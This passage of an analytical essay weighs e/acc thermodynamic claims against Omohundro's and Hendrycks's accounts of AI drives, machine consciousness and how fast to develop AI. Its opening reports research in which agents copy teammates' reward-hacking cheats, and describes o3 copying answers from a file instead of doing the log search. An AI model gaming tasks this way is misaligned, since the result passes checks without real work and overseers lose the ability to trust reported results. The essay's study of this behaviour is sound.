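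Some traits already spread without anyone choosing them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the cheat had passed, 94% of them cheated. Most copied the cheat even when it was labelled as having failed. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, as did 2% of the rest.

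This supports Hendrycks's assumption that traits can carry over, at least for behaviour within a team of agents. It does not show that the cheats would survive a determined effort to remove them. It also does not suggest that selection favours dissipation, because cheating is often less work than solving the problem. In one of Thaman's examples, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps to do honestly. Instead, it found a file with the answers and copied them in two steps.

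### If an AI system sought energy

Suppose an advanced AI system began buying power stations. A supporter of e/acc could attribute this to thermodynamics, but Omohundro and Hendrycks could just as easily cite it as support for their own explanations. To tell the explanations apart, observers would need to look at what the system did with the energy.

| What the AI system does | Omohundro's argument | Hendrycks's argument | MEP, in Swenson's version |
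|---|---|---|---|
| Acquires electricity and uses it on its task | Yes | Yes, if it helps the system spread | Yes |
| Stores fuel for a harder task next year | Yes | Yes, if it helps the system spread | No |
| Burns spare power to no purpose | No | No | Yes |

Swenson's law is about the fastest path to dissipation at every moment, and when a full fuel tank has a burner next to it, burning the fuel is faster than storing it. This is true even if, as a defender of MEP might answer, storing the fuel leads to more dissipation in the end.

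Researchers could run a small version of this test now by giving agents trained in many different ways control of a charged battery and a useless heater, then setting a task that needs the battery's charge a week later. If the agents kept switching the heater on even though it lowered their scores, Omohundro's argument could not explain it.

### Are unconscious machines at a disadvantage?

Jezos expects thermodynamics to favour conscious machines over "zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is usually a physical duplicate of a conscious being but lacks consciousness. A duplicate would capture the same energy and release the same heat, so thermodynamics could not favour one over the other. Jezos must mean machines that have similar abilities but work differently inside.

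To test that claim, researchers would have to measure how much free energy a conscious machine and an equally able but non-conscious one each captured and used, and let copies of both compete for the same supply. Nobody has been able to do this because there is no agreed test for machine consciousness.

Yonatan Sanz Perl and colleagues, in *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics as a signature of consciousness* (2021), analysed brain recordings from monkeys and people who were awake, asleep or under anaesthesia. Brain activity was further from equilibrium, with a higher rate of entropy production, when the subjects were awake. But the researchers calculated this rate from patterns in the recorded signals rather than by measuring heat. Anaesthesia also stops a monkey from looking for food, so the comparison doesn't separate consciousness from ability.

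*Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments of Increasing Complexity* (2014), by Larissa Albantakis and colleagues, gives Jezos's view more support. It describes a simulation in which simple artificial creatures evolved to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. In harder versions of the game, the creatures tended to evolve networks with more integrated information, a measure of how far a network works as a whole rather than as separate parts. Such a network can do more with the same number of parts. Integrated information theory identifies this quantity with consciousness, so if the theory is right, consciousness might come with an advantage.

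Integrated information theory is very controversial, though, and the simulation did not measure energy. The theory also implies that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, however sophisticated its program. If that is right, today's AI systems are already zombies, and companies are rapidly building data centres to run them. Anyone who uses the theory to argue that zombies are outcompeted has to explain why the use of these systems is expanding.

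### Reasons to accelerate

If nobody can resist a tendency, there is no need to advocate for it. Verdon answers that people can still choose whether to take part, but then they need a reason to, and the tendency's existence doesn't give them one. In a comment under Jezos's notes, a reader imagines a doctor who could treat a patient's cancer but declines because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about what happens to the nutrients, but that isn't a reason to let her die.

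People might be able to change when advanced AI arrives but not whether it arrives. An advocate could then sensibly argue for building it sooner, but the argument would have to be based on the benefits of having it sooner, such as earlier cures for diseases. Someone else could argue for building it later, to leave more time to make it safe.

E/acc's best answer is to argue openly that intelligent life is worth preserving. Jezos calls life and intelligence a "very special state of matter", and warns that a civilisation that tries to stand still is heading for catastrophic failure. Many people want intelligent life to last, and anyone who does has a reason to care about growth. Physics is then needed only to help work out which actions will make intelligence last.

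This is a much better argument than the appeal to the will of the universe, but it doesn't settle how fast to develop AI. Bostrom considered a similar value in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he argued that every year of delay in settling the galaxies loses an enormous number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so he estimated that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On those figures, someone who wants intelligence to spread as far as possible should accept a long pause if it makes the outcome even slightly safer. Jezos would have to show that a pause adds to the risk, for example by leaving people exposed to other dangers for longer.

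He also argues that human intelligence would never have appeared if all our ancestral species had feared evolutionary forks. That is true, but those species are now extinct. A *Homo erectus* that foresaw us might have been glad or sorry, depending on what it cared about.

Jezos wants "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to spread to the stars, and he counts on thermodynamics to spread both together. If unconscious machines capture energy just as well as conscious ones, the process he wants to accelerate could fill the galaxy with unconscious machines. By his own values, that would be a reason to slow down until someone can tell which machines are conscious.
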